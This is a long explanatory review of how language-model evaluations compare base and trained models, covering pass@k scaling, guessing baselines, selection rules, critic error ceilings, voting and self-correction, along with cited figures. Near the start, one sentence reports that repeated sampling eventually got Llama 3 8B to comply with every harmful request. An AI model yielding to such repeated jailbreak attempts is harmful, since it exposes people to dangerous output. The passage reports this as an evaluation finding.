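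Schaeffer and colleagues also proved a general version. Suppose that, near p = 0, the density of problems with success chance p behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, and under mild conditions the implication also runs the other way. (This b is positive, while the exponent in the earlier formula is negative.) A small b means many nearly impossible problems and slow progress. Without the tail, the power law disappears. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, every request eventually succeeded, and failure fell faster than any power law.

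These results affect how one can express the benefit of training. Brown and colleagues noticed that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis. If training only shifted the curve, it would be equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor, such as five, at any level of coverage. But *Don't Let Gains FADE* found that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, flattened the curve on SWE-bench Verified, reducing its slope from 0.39 to 0.34. When the slopes differ, the factor depends on the level of coverage.

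Predicting a crossing beyond the number of attempts drawn is risky. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per problem determine pass@k only up to k = n, except in special cases, even with an unlimited supply of problems. In their examples from Brown and colleagues' data, sixteen attempts per problem left the failure rate at k = 1,000 uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier ways of fitting pass@k curves, but a better fit still relies on an assumption about problems the model has hardly ever solved.

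### When guessing is enough

On a question with four options, a blind guesser has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. Suppose a trained model answers 60% of questions correctly and always gives the same answer to each question, so its pass@k stays at 60%. The guesser overtakes it at k = 4, with a score of 68%. On such a test, a start model can score higher than the trained model at large k just because its answers are more varied.

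Several researchers therefore remove multiple-choice questions before computing pass@k. *ProxyThinker* (2025) did so on a visual mathematics test, leaving 114 problems. *INFUSER* (2026) left out tests that were purely multiple-choice. Its trained model scored higher than the starting model up to k = 128 on four mathematics tests, but their pass@k curves crossed at k = 4 on BBEH, a test of general reasoning.

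Removing these questions doesn't remove all guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The start model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. Picking among the 30 values at random, with equal probability, would reach 97% after 100 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the running example, the start model meets this threshold on every problem at τ = 0.03, while the trained model meets it only on the easy half. At τ = 0.8, the start model meets it on no problems and the trained model still meets it on half. On five kinds of generated mathematics problems, the start model's Cover@τ fell from 14.9% at τ = 0.2 to 1.1% at τ = 0.8, while the same model's score after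 GRPO fell from 22.7% to 12.0%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to the lowest thresholds, where problems solved only by lucky guesses count in full. Problems that the model solves rarely but by sound reasoning also count there, and a high threshold excludes both kinds. Yet rare successes can be useful. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker would accept a model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts.

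Reading the solutions can show whether a model reasoned its way to a correct answer or guessed it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports this check for grade-school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one solution was valid for 24 of the start model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so guessing evidently explained few of those successes. For code, a demanding set of tests largely rules out luck, because a random program is very unlikely to pass.

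### When a failed attempt does harm

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, no matter how many fail. This is reasonable for proofs, because wrong ones can be discarded, but not for an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because its failed attempts have already done damage by the time an oracle finds the successful one.

In the running example, the start model fails on average once before its first success at an easy task, and the trained model fails about once in every nine tasks. If a user needs eight easy tasks in a row without a failure, the start model, which leads on pass@8, succeeds 0.4% of the time (0.5^8), and the trained model succeeds 43% of the time (0.9^8).

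*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) suggests two scoring rules that fit such cases, although it introduces them to guard against cheap random guessers. One counts a problem as solved only if all k attempts succeed, and the other penalises each failure. A developer who can run the attempts in a sandbox and carry out only the one that passed can still use pass@k.

### Crossings too far out to matter

Suppose a start model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time, and training raises this to 99.98%. With an oracle, the start model needs 20 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model. If each problem instead consists of ten such sums, all of which must be right, the trained model still succeeds 99.8% of the time, but the start model's chance per attempt drops to 0.35^10, or about 0.003%. The start model then needs about 225,000 attempts to match the trained model, and more if the trained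 model also benefits from extra attempts.

Brown and colleagues note that any model, however weak, will eventually produce the right text if it gives some probability to every possible text and has no limit on attempts. Saying that the start model overtakes the trained one is therefore of little use without the number of attempts. Researchers disagree about how many attempts to allow. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* regards 128 or even 1,024 as practical.

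The number of attempts needed to reach the crossing also depends on when the oracle checks the answers. The start model is as accurate on each sum in the ten-sum problem as it is on the single sum, but one error now makes the whole attempt fail. If the oracle checked each sum before the model moved on to the next, the start model could reach the same 99.8% with up to 20 tries per sum, or at most 200 additions in total.

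## How the selection rule changes the gap

When an oracle chooses among four attempts from each model, the start model in the running example overtakes the trained one, by 56.1% to 53.9%. Most users have no oracle, so they have to submit one of the four answers without knowing which are right. The rule they use to choose can put the trained model ahead again.

### Seven ways to choose

| Rule | What it submits | What it requires |
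|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any attempt, with equal probability | Nothing |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Answers that a program can compare |
| Self-judgement | The attempt the model itself picks as best | Another call to the same model |
| Learned critic | The attempt with the highest score | A model trained to score attempts |
| Unit tests | A program that passes | Tests and a safe place to run code |
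| First that passes | The first attempt a critic accepts | A critic that can accept or reject |
| Oracle | A correct attempt whenever there is one | Known answers or a perfect checker |

Choosing one of the n samples at random scores the same on average as a single attempt. A selection rule has to beat this to be worth using, and a bad one can do worse.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which compares attempts with each other, from verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt separately. Ranking always produces an answer, while verification may reject every attempt but lets the user stop at the first one that passes. A proof checker is the usual example of an oracle verifier, since any proof it accepts is valid.

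### Coverage and selection

A best-of-n system succeeds only if at least one attempt is correct and the rule picks a correct one:

P(success) = P(some attempt is correct) × P(a correct one is picked | some attempt is correct).

The first factor is coverage, or pass@n. The second factor is 1 for an oracle. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proves that a rule that only picks from a given set of attempts cannot score above their coverage, because it can get a problem right only if at least one of the attempts is right. A better critic can bring the score closer to coverage, but raising coverage requires better attempts.

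Coverage can be much higher than majority-vote accuracy. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH problems reached 98% with thousands of attempts, while its majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. Comparing a trained model with the 98% figure would hold it to a score that majority voting could not reach.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Suppose a critic accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the user keeps sampling until it accepts something. If each attempt is right with probability p, there are three possible outcomes each time:

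- The attempt is right and the critic accepts it, with probability pt.
- The attempt is wrong and the critic accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The critic rejects the attempt, and the user draws another.

Rejections only delay the result. The probability that the submitted answer is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

and it doesn't depend on the budget. Unless f is zero, even unlimited sampling leaves the user with some wrong answers.

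A limited budget adds the possibility that the critic accepts nothing. Writing s for the chance of acceptance per attempt, pt + (1 − p)f, Iyengar gives the probability of submitting a right answer within N attempts as

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The same formula applies if the user draws all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones.

A critic that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. On an easy problem, the start model's odds rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, so 82% of its accepted answers are right. On a hard problem, they rise from 1:19 to 4.5:19, so 19% are right. The average across the two problems is 50.5%. For the trained model, 97.6% of accepted answers are right on the easy problem and 8.4% on the hard one, for an average of 53.0%.

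| Attempts allowed | Start, oracle | Trained, oracle | Start, this critic | Trained, this critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 41.4% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 57.5% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| 30 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 50.5% | 53.0% |

With oracle selection, the start model was ahead at four attempts, but with this critic the trained model leads at every budget. At eight attempts, the start model still has higher coverage. However, when at least one of its attempts is right, selection with the critic gives a right answer only 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained model, which produces fewer wrong answers alongside its right ones.

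With a somewhat better critic, the start model would have the higher ceiling. If f were 0.1, its ceiling would be 61.1%, compared with 57.1% for the trained model. The ceilings are equal when f is about 0.155. Whether several attempts can make up for the missing training depends on the critic's error rate, so a comparison needs to take that rate into account.

With only one attempt, the critic lowers both scores, because it rejects some correct answers and no other attempt can replace them. Iyengar found the same with a coding agent, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when a critic filtered its only run at a fixed threshold.

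In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested the effect of critic errors directly by applying different selectors to the same attempts. The attempts came from a 1-billion-parameter start model, sampled 32 times on each of 512 GSM8K problems. Some selectors were the exact grader with a fixed share of its verdicts flipped at random.

| Selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact grader (oracle) | 77.2% |
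| Grader with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Grader with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Check of answer format only | 21.3% |
| Grader with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

Flipping one in ten of the critic's verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and it lowered the score by 24 points. With the average success rate of 20.9%, the formula would predict a score of about 70%, far above the measured 53.1%. As with pass@k, the formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. On the problems the model seldom solves, most of the answers the critic accepts are wrong. The format check did not help, because an answer in the right format was hardly more likely to be correct.

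### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests are among the most trusted critics, but a small set can miss errors. Stroebl and colleagues studied this with HumanEval, the 164 programming problems OpenAI wrote to test Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. Both have extended versions with many more hidden tests. The researchers used the original tests as the critic and the extended ones as the final check on correctness. For HumanEval, they had at least 200 attempts per problem from each model.

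One problem asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded them down to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Of the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. The relationship was close to linear across several families of models. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's single attempt, the weak model can't catch up through repeated sampling, however many attempts it makes. Several models in the study could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o for this reason.

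The same reasoning applies to a start model and its trained version, although Stroebl and colleagues compared different models rather than one model before and after training. A developer can check it by measuring what share of the start model's accepted answers are correct. If that share is below the trained model's single-attempt score, more sampling with the same critic won't close the gap.

### Why the best number of attempts can be small

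In the formula above, extra attempts never lower the score, because submitting a wrong answer is no worse than submitting nothing. Most benchmarks score answers this way, but a program with a hidden bug may do more damage than no program.

Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed the tests, and a penalty for a program that passed but was wrong. They varied the penalty from 0 to 8 points and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. The best limit was often below ten, even though the score deducted nothing for extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

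After the early attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly hard ones, so coverage grows more and more slowly. Later attempts are also riskier, because a passing answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

The running example follows the same pattern. Of the start model's answers that pass on the first attempt, 63% are right, compared with only 47% of those that pass on the third, after two rejections. If a wrong submission loses as many points as a right one gains, the start model should stop after two attempts and the trained model after one. They then earn an average of 0.13 and 0.31 points per problem, respectively, a much wider relative gap than the one between their ceilings.

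The result varies between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose only slowly, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used human-written tests, and noted that tests written by language models might reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones.

### Whether the critic treats both models alike

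So far, t and f have been the same for both models. Training can change them, because it changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass HumanEval's original tests. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose steadily with ability across 17 models. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can be lower for stronger models, so both results can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

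If training makes errors harder to detect, f goes up. If f rises to 0.3 for the trained model only, that model's ceiling in the running example falls from 53.0% to 51.1%, barely above the start model's 50.5%. Researchers should therefore measure the critic's error rates separately on each model's attempts.

Adjusting the acceptance threshold can correct part of the difference for critics that give a numerical score, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce.

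### A critic trained on real use

Many tasks have no adequate tests, so the developer has to train a critic. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one for coding agents, which edit files and run commands to complete a request. They divided records of real users' sessions into about 150,000 pieces of work. They knew how much of the agent's code had survived into the final version for only 4% of these, so they had another language model label every piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. They then trained a critic with 4 billion parameters to predict both the features and the code's survival.

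The critic's test on SWE-bench Verified used eight runs at each of 500 software bugs, four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Claude Opus 4.5. The scores cover only the 148 bugs on which some runs succeeded and others failed. Random choice solved 57.9% of these, and the critic's top-ranked run solved 73.8%. An oracle that always picks a successful run would have solved 100%, so the critic captured a little over a third of the possible gain over random choice. Every selection rule gives the same result on the other 352 bugs, so the critic's advantage over random choice across all 500 was about 4.7 points.

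The critic also worked as an early-stopping rule. The program checked the runs one at a time and submitted the first that the critic scored above 0.5. This beat random choice by 17.7 points and used an average of 1.35 runs instead of eight. The gain was slightly larger than from ranking all eight runs, but by fewer than three bugs. The number of runs matters more when comparing with a trained model, because a start model that averages 1.35 runs uses far less compute than one that always makes eight.

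The critic's usefulness depended heavily on its training data. A version trained only on runs from benchmark-style tasks scored 45.6%, more than 12 points worse than random choice. Another version, trained only on code survival without the 24 features, chose among four runs and beat random choice by 7.0 points for Sonnet but did 8.1 points worse than random for Opus. The full critic gained 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. A critic can therefore improve one model's results and worsen another's, and a start model and its trained version may differ enough for this to matter.

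Ranking answers by score also has a different accuracy limit from accepting or rejecting them. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy depends on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are right, and some of these may have been scored too high by mistake. Iyengar tested a combined score from several judges and reward models. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

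### What a majority vote can reach

A majority vote needs no critic, but it also has a ceiling. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its score approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and they found that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts. More attempts hurt on problems where the most common answer is wrong, because a single attempt may happen to be right but a large vote almost never is.

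Suppose that in the running example the right answer is the most common one on every easy problem, and a wrong answer is the most common one on every hard problem. Both models then score 50% in a vote over many attempts. The vote adds 22.5 points to the start model's score and only 4 to the trained model's, so the trained model's 18.5-point lead disappears. Training that makes a right answer more common when it is already the most common improves single attempts but doesn't raise the score of a large vote. To raise that score, training has to change which answer is the most common on some problems.

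Di and colleagues prove that neither majority voting nor best-of-n is guaranteed to improve with more attempts. Majority voting can fail when several wrong answers are each more common than the right one, and weighting the votes by an accurate reward model does not always fix this. They propose a hybrid rule that discards rare answers and submits the highest-scoring of the rest, and they prove that, unlike the other two rules, it does not get worse with more attempts.

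Essays and summaries rarely match word for word, so a program can't pick the most common one by counting matches. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead asked the model to pick the response most consistent with the others. With eight samples per GSM8K problem from Google's PaLM 2-L, random choice scored 82.9%, an ordinary vote 90.4% and the model's choice 90.2%. On a test of open-ended questions where no vote was possible, the share of truthful answers was 62.9% with random choice and 67.7% with the model's choice.

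### The same eight answers, judged or counted

That prompt asked which response agreed with the others. Asking a model which of its answers is correct can give much worse results, as Mirzaei (2026) found in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, a study of methods meant to improve reasoning without training. Such methods usually make the model write more text, which can raise accuracy by itself, so Mirzaei compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

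The study covered seven methods:

- step-by-step reasoning in one attempt
- writing a plan before solving the problem
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting
- Reflexion, in which the model retries if it judges its answer wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries
- best-of-8, with the model choosing among its own answers
- a debate among three copies of the model

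Mirzaei ran all seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four of them on the 7-billion-parameter model. Each run used 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. No method had access to the right answers.

To compare methods at equal token counts, Mirzaei first drew 16 attempts at every problem. Mirzaei then estimated the accuracy of a vote over N attempts by picking N of the 16 at random, taking the vote and adding up the tokens in those attempts. Repeating this 200 times for each of eight values of N between 1 and 16 gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token it generated, including its criticism and judging, and read the vote's accuracy at that count off the curve, interpolating linearly between values of N where needed.

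For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, for instance, Self-Refine and a single step-by-step attempt both scored 66.7%, but Self-Refine used 2,627 tokens per problem and the single attempt used 543. Voting with as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0%. A comparison with only the single attempt would show that Self-Refine didn't improve accuracy, but not that voting could have raised it by about six points with the same number of tokens.

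No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, a method did reliably worse, and in all ten the model criticised, retried or chose among its own answers. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a stricter correction for testing 36 comparisons at once. But Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and self-chosen best-of-8 scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

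Best-of-8 allowed an even cleaner test, because Mirzaei could take the eight answers the model had chosen from and count them instead:

| Model size and test | One attempt | Model chooses from eight | Vote over the same eight | Vote's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
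| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

A poor selection rule can cancel the whole benefit of extra attempts. Suppose training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 to 60% in one attempt. The trained model would beat the start model by 8 points if the start model chose among its own eight answers, but would lose by more than 9 points if a program chose by counting them.

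At 7 billion parameters, the vote's lead was too small to distinguish from zero, mainly because the larger model's choice agreed with the vote more often. On MATH-500, the two disagreed on 55 of 150 problems at 1.5 billion parameters and on 24 at 7 billion. To beat the vote, the model's choice would have to be right more than half the time when the two disagreed and one of them was right. It was right 9.5% of the time for the smallest model and 33.3% for the largest.

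*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) likewise judges a selector by how many of the vote's wrong answers it corrects and how many of the vote's right answers it replaces with wrong ones. The selector can improve on the vote's score by at most the difference between coverage and that score.

Reflexion shows how self-judgement can fail as an acceptance rule. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its first answer correct on every problem in both tests, so it never retried. In the earlier formula, t and f were both 1, so the chance of a right answer stayed at p. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K problems and 31% of MATH-500 problems.

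### How far these results extend

Mirzaei tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so self-judgement may work better in larger ones. The study cites earlier work in which a model of about this size, trained to check its answers, beat voting. Both tests use mathematics problems with a single right answer, which suits voting. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where criticism may help more and there are no matching answers to count.

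The judging prompt may also have made the models worse at choosing solutions. Mirzaei used one short prompt that showed all eight solutions together, and the smallest model picked the first one about three-quarters of the time. Scoring each solution separately might have worked better.

The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is also harder to interpret because a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer cut off some long solutions to MATH-500 problems. Mirzaei repeated the comparison on the 109 problems for which every method and every sample had produced a readable answer. On these, the model's own choice beat a vote using the same compute by 2.7 points, whereas it had trailed by 2.4 points in the original comparison. These problems were probably easier than the rest, so neither figure is conclusive, and the evidence against self-judgement is strong only for the two smaller models.

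### Testing the rule before the comparison

Another problem is that a critic much stronger than the start model may work out the answer itself and then pick the attempt that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined this in questions about videos and found that, of five critics judging the same answers, the weakest gained the most from seeing them. A strong critic's high score may therefore depend little on the attempts it had to choose from. This can be checked by having the critic answer the questions without seeing the attempts. If it scores as well, the result reflects the critic's ability more than the start model's.

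No rule was best in every setting in Iyengar's experiments, which used public data on mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small pilot, typically 32 attempts at each of a set of problems with known answers. It uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the critic errs, then predicts which combination of models, attempts and critic calls will score highest within a budget. On problems outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best available. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

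One selection rule was to take a majority vote over several judge calls. On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference because the judges often made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. For the coding agent, SPLIT used no critic with one run, a lenient threshold with two runs and a stricter one with four or more.

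When a model is compared before and after training, the pilot has to include attempts from both versions, since the best threshold for one may be wrong for the other. The problems used to tune the threshold, like those used to tune prompts and sampling settings, should not be part of the final test.

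## Giving both sides the same feedback

When a critic picks among the start model's attempts at a problem, it supplies information about that problem. The trained model has also benefited from a critic's information, but earlier and usually about other problems. A fair comparison has to account for both uses of the critic.

Feedback is any information about an attempt's quality that reaches a model or its selector. It can be a pass or fail, a numerical score, or a written critique. It can arrive during training, between attempts at the same problem, or after all the attempts, when the selector chooses among them.

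Feedback can also go to different recipients. When a program fails a unit test, a training algorithm can use the failure to make similar programs less likely. The software that runs the model can draw another attempt, and a selector can discard the failed one. Someone can also paste the error message into the model's next prompt.

### What a trained model has already received

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write fast programs for graphics processors. At each step of their main training run, they took 8 tasks and scored 64 programs per task for correctness and speed, which makes about 20,000 scores over 40 steps. These scores determined how the model's weights changed, but they aren't part of its input when it gets a new task.

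A start model with one attempt and no critic lacks both the training and the critic's information. Letting a critic choose among the start model's attempts adds the information without the training. *Spurious Rewards* trained models on random rewards, which changes the weights but gives no information about which answers are good. Scores still rose, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the critic's judgements.

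### Five conditions to compare

| Condition | Content of the feedback | When it arrives | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | – |
| Retry with a stop signal | Pass or fail | After each attempt | The software that runs the model |
| Selection by the critic | A score for each attempt | After all the attempts | The selector |
| Critique shown to the next attempt | An explanation or error message | Between attempts | The model, through its prompt |
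| Training on the critic | A score for each training attempt | Before the test | The model's weights |

A retry starts with no memory of the failed attempt, and the model never receives any feedback, but the stop signal can still raise the score. If the signal is always accurate, the score is pass@k, so four attempts raise the start model's score in the running example from 27.5% to 56.1%.

To measure what a critique adds, a researcher should compare it with these retries. Suppose a critique doubles the start model's chance on hard problems, from 5% to 10%, in every attempt after the first. The score after four tries rises by about 6 points to 62.2%. Comparing 62.2% with a single attempt would suggest a gain of almost 35 points. Now suppose the critique instead misleads the model on easy problems, lowering its chance there from 50% to 30%. The score after four tries falls to 50.7%, which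 is 5 points worse than retrying without the critique but still 23 points better than a single attempt.

A message such as "Incorrect, please try again" gives the model less information than a critique but more than a fresh start, because the context then includes the earlier answer and shows that it was wrong. *DRIFT* (2026) adapts several training methods to one fixed message of this kind, so none of them benefits from a more helpful hint, but some use two turns and others use five.

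Written critiques are harder to equalise. *MulFeRL* (2026) tests every trained model with critiques that may point out errors and suggest repairs but must not reveal the correct answer, so that a model can't score well by copying it. The prompts that produce the critiques still differ between methods, so some models may get better advice than others.

### Gains that came from knowing when to stop

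In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and then tries to improve it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that early studies of the method had relied on a hidden stop signal. The software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped if they matched. Otherwise the model reviewed its answer and tried again. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date, allowing up to two rounds of self-correction. They then ran two rounds without the stop signal.

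| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with stop signal | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Self-correction raised every score when the models had the stop signal and lowered every score when they didn't. The signal kept the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which they often did without it.

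Huang and colleagues also tested how much the signal could achieve with no reasoning at all. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions with five options each. Whenever the model's first answer was wrong, they replaced its revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. The first guess is right with probability 1/4 and the second, if needed, with probability 1/3, so two guesses correct half of the errors:

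1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

Guessing raises GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reaches by revising its own answers. It raises GPT-4's score to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% from GPT-4's own revisions. GPT-4 answered 200 questions and corrected 7 of its 36 errors, while guessing would correct 18 on average. After four guesses the score is 100%, because only the right option is left.

For GSM8K, the natural control is to draw fresh attempts with the same stop signal. Guessing is not a useful control there because the answer can be any number.

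A random control can be just as informative for newer methods. In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text on histories of failed attempts at physical puzzles, then tested them on games not used in training. On the first attempt at a pool game, an agent that chose its shots at random succeeded 2.3% of the time, while the start model, with 3 billion parameters, and a version trained with reinforcement learning both scored zero. With up to 15 attempts, the random agent succeeded 48% of the time, the start model 50% and the trained version 55%. Most of the improvement over 15 attempts therefore required no learning from failure. The trained model did much better than chance on PHYRE, one of the two games used in training, where it solved 34.5% of the puzzles within ten attempts, compared with 10.8% for the random agent and 5.9% for the start model.

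Feedback prompts can also contain instructions that the first prompt left out. In one task from an earlier study of self-correction, a model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, but the feedback prompt included a question about which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to use every concept to the first prompt, the model's first answers covered more of the concepts than the earlier study's self-corrected answers.

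### A fair first answer

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on self-correction up to May 2024 and provides a checklist for later studies. It distinguishes three questions that researchers had often confused: whether a model can improve its own best answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than what other methods produce.

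The first two questions require what Kamoi and colleagues call the best-possible initial response, a first answer produced with the same information that the correction step can use. If the correction step can search the web, for example, the model should be able to search before it first answers. They make an exception for running code, because a model can't easily use a code interpreter to improve a program before writing it. They found many studies that had started from a weak first answer or had used the correct answers, either as a signal to stop or as a message to the model.

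Their checklist has several requirements that also apply to comparisons of start and trained models:

- State which question the experiment is meant to answer.
- Don't use the correct answers during the procedure.
- Prompt the model well for its first answer.
- If fine-tuning improves the correction step, fine-tune the model that writes the first answer too, as far as possible.
- Report how many annotations and how much computation the fine-tuning needed.
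- To show that a method is better than others, compare it with strong baselines at similar computing cost.

Researchers who report that self-correction fails should also use strong prompts for the correction step, and say so if they left out tools that real users would have.

Kamoi and colleagues hold that experiments that use the correct answers can't settle any of their three questions. Huang and colleagues accept such experiments as a measure of what a model could do with a perfect verifier, which is realistic for some programming tasks. Excluding correct answers makes sense when judging a product, but not when testing whether training added an ability.

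### Retrying with and without memory

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models that operate websites do better when they take notes on their failures than when they simply try again. The study used three models and two existing sets of tasks. MiniWoB has 64 families of small web tasks, with ten cases from each, and every new trial presents a fresh instance from the same family. In WebShop, the model has to buy a product that fits a request. The study used 100 of these requests, and each stayed the same from trial to trial.

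Every method got up to six complete trials, with the same limit on actions in each, and stopped at the first success. For each case, Bai and colleagues ran the first trial once and used its result for all the methods, so luck in the first trial could not favour any of them. The reference was memory-free retry, in which the model starts again with only the task in its prompt. They compared it with three existing ways of using failures:

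- Reflexion adds the model's written reflections on its failures to the next prompt.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet maintains one sheet of advice and replaces it after each failure.
- ACE adds new entries to a growing playbook.

VRL-Bench adapted the last two, which were designed to carry lessons from one task to another, so that they could learn only from failures in the current case.

The table gives the percentage of cases solved within six trials. Its first row follows from the recovery rates that Bai and colleagues report. The last row is VEX², their own method.

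| | MiniWoB: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB: GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB: GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop: GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop: GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial only | 75.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 39 | 28 | 33 |
| Memory-free retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
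| ACE (adapted) | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

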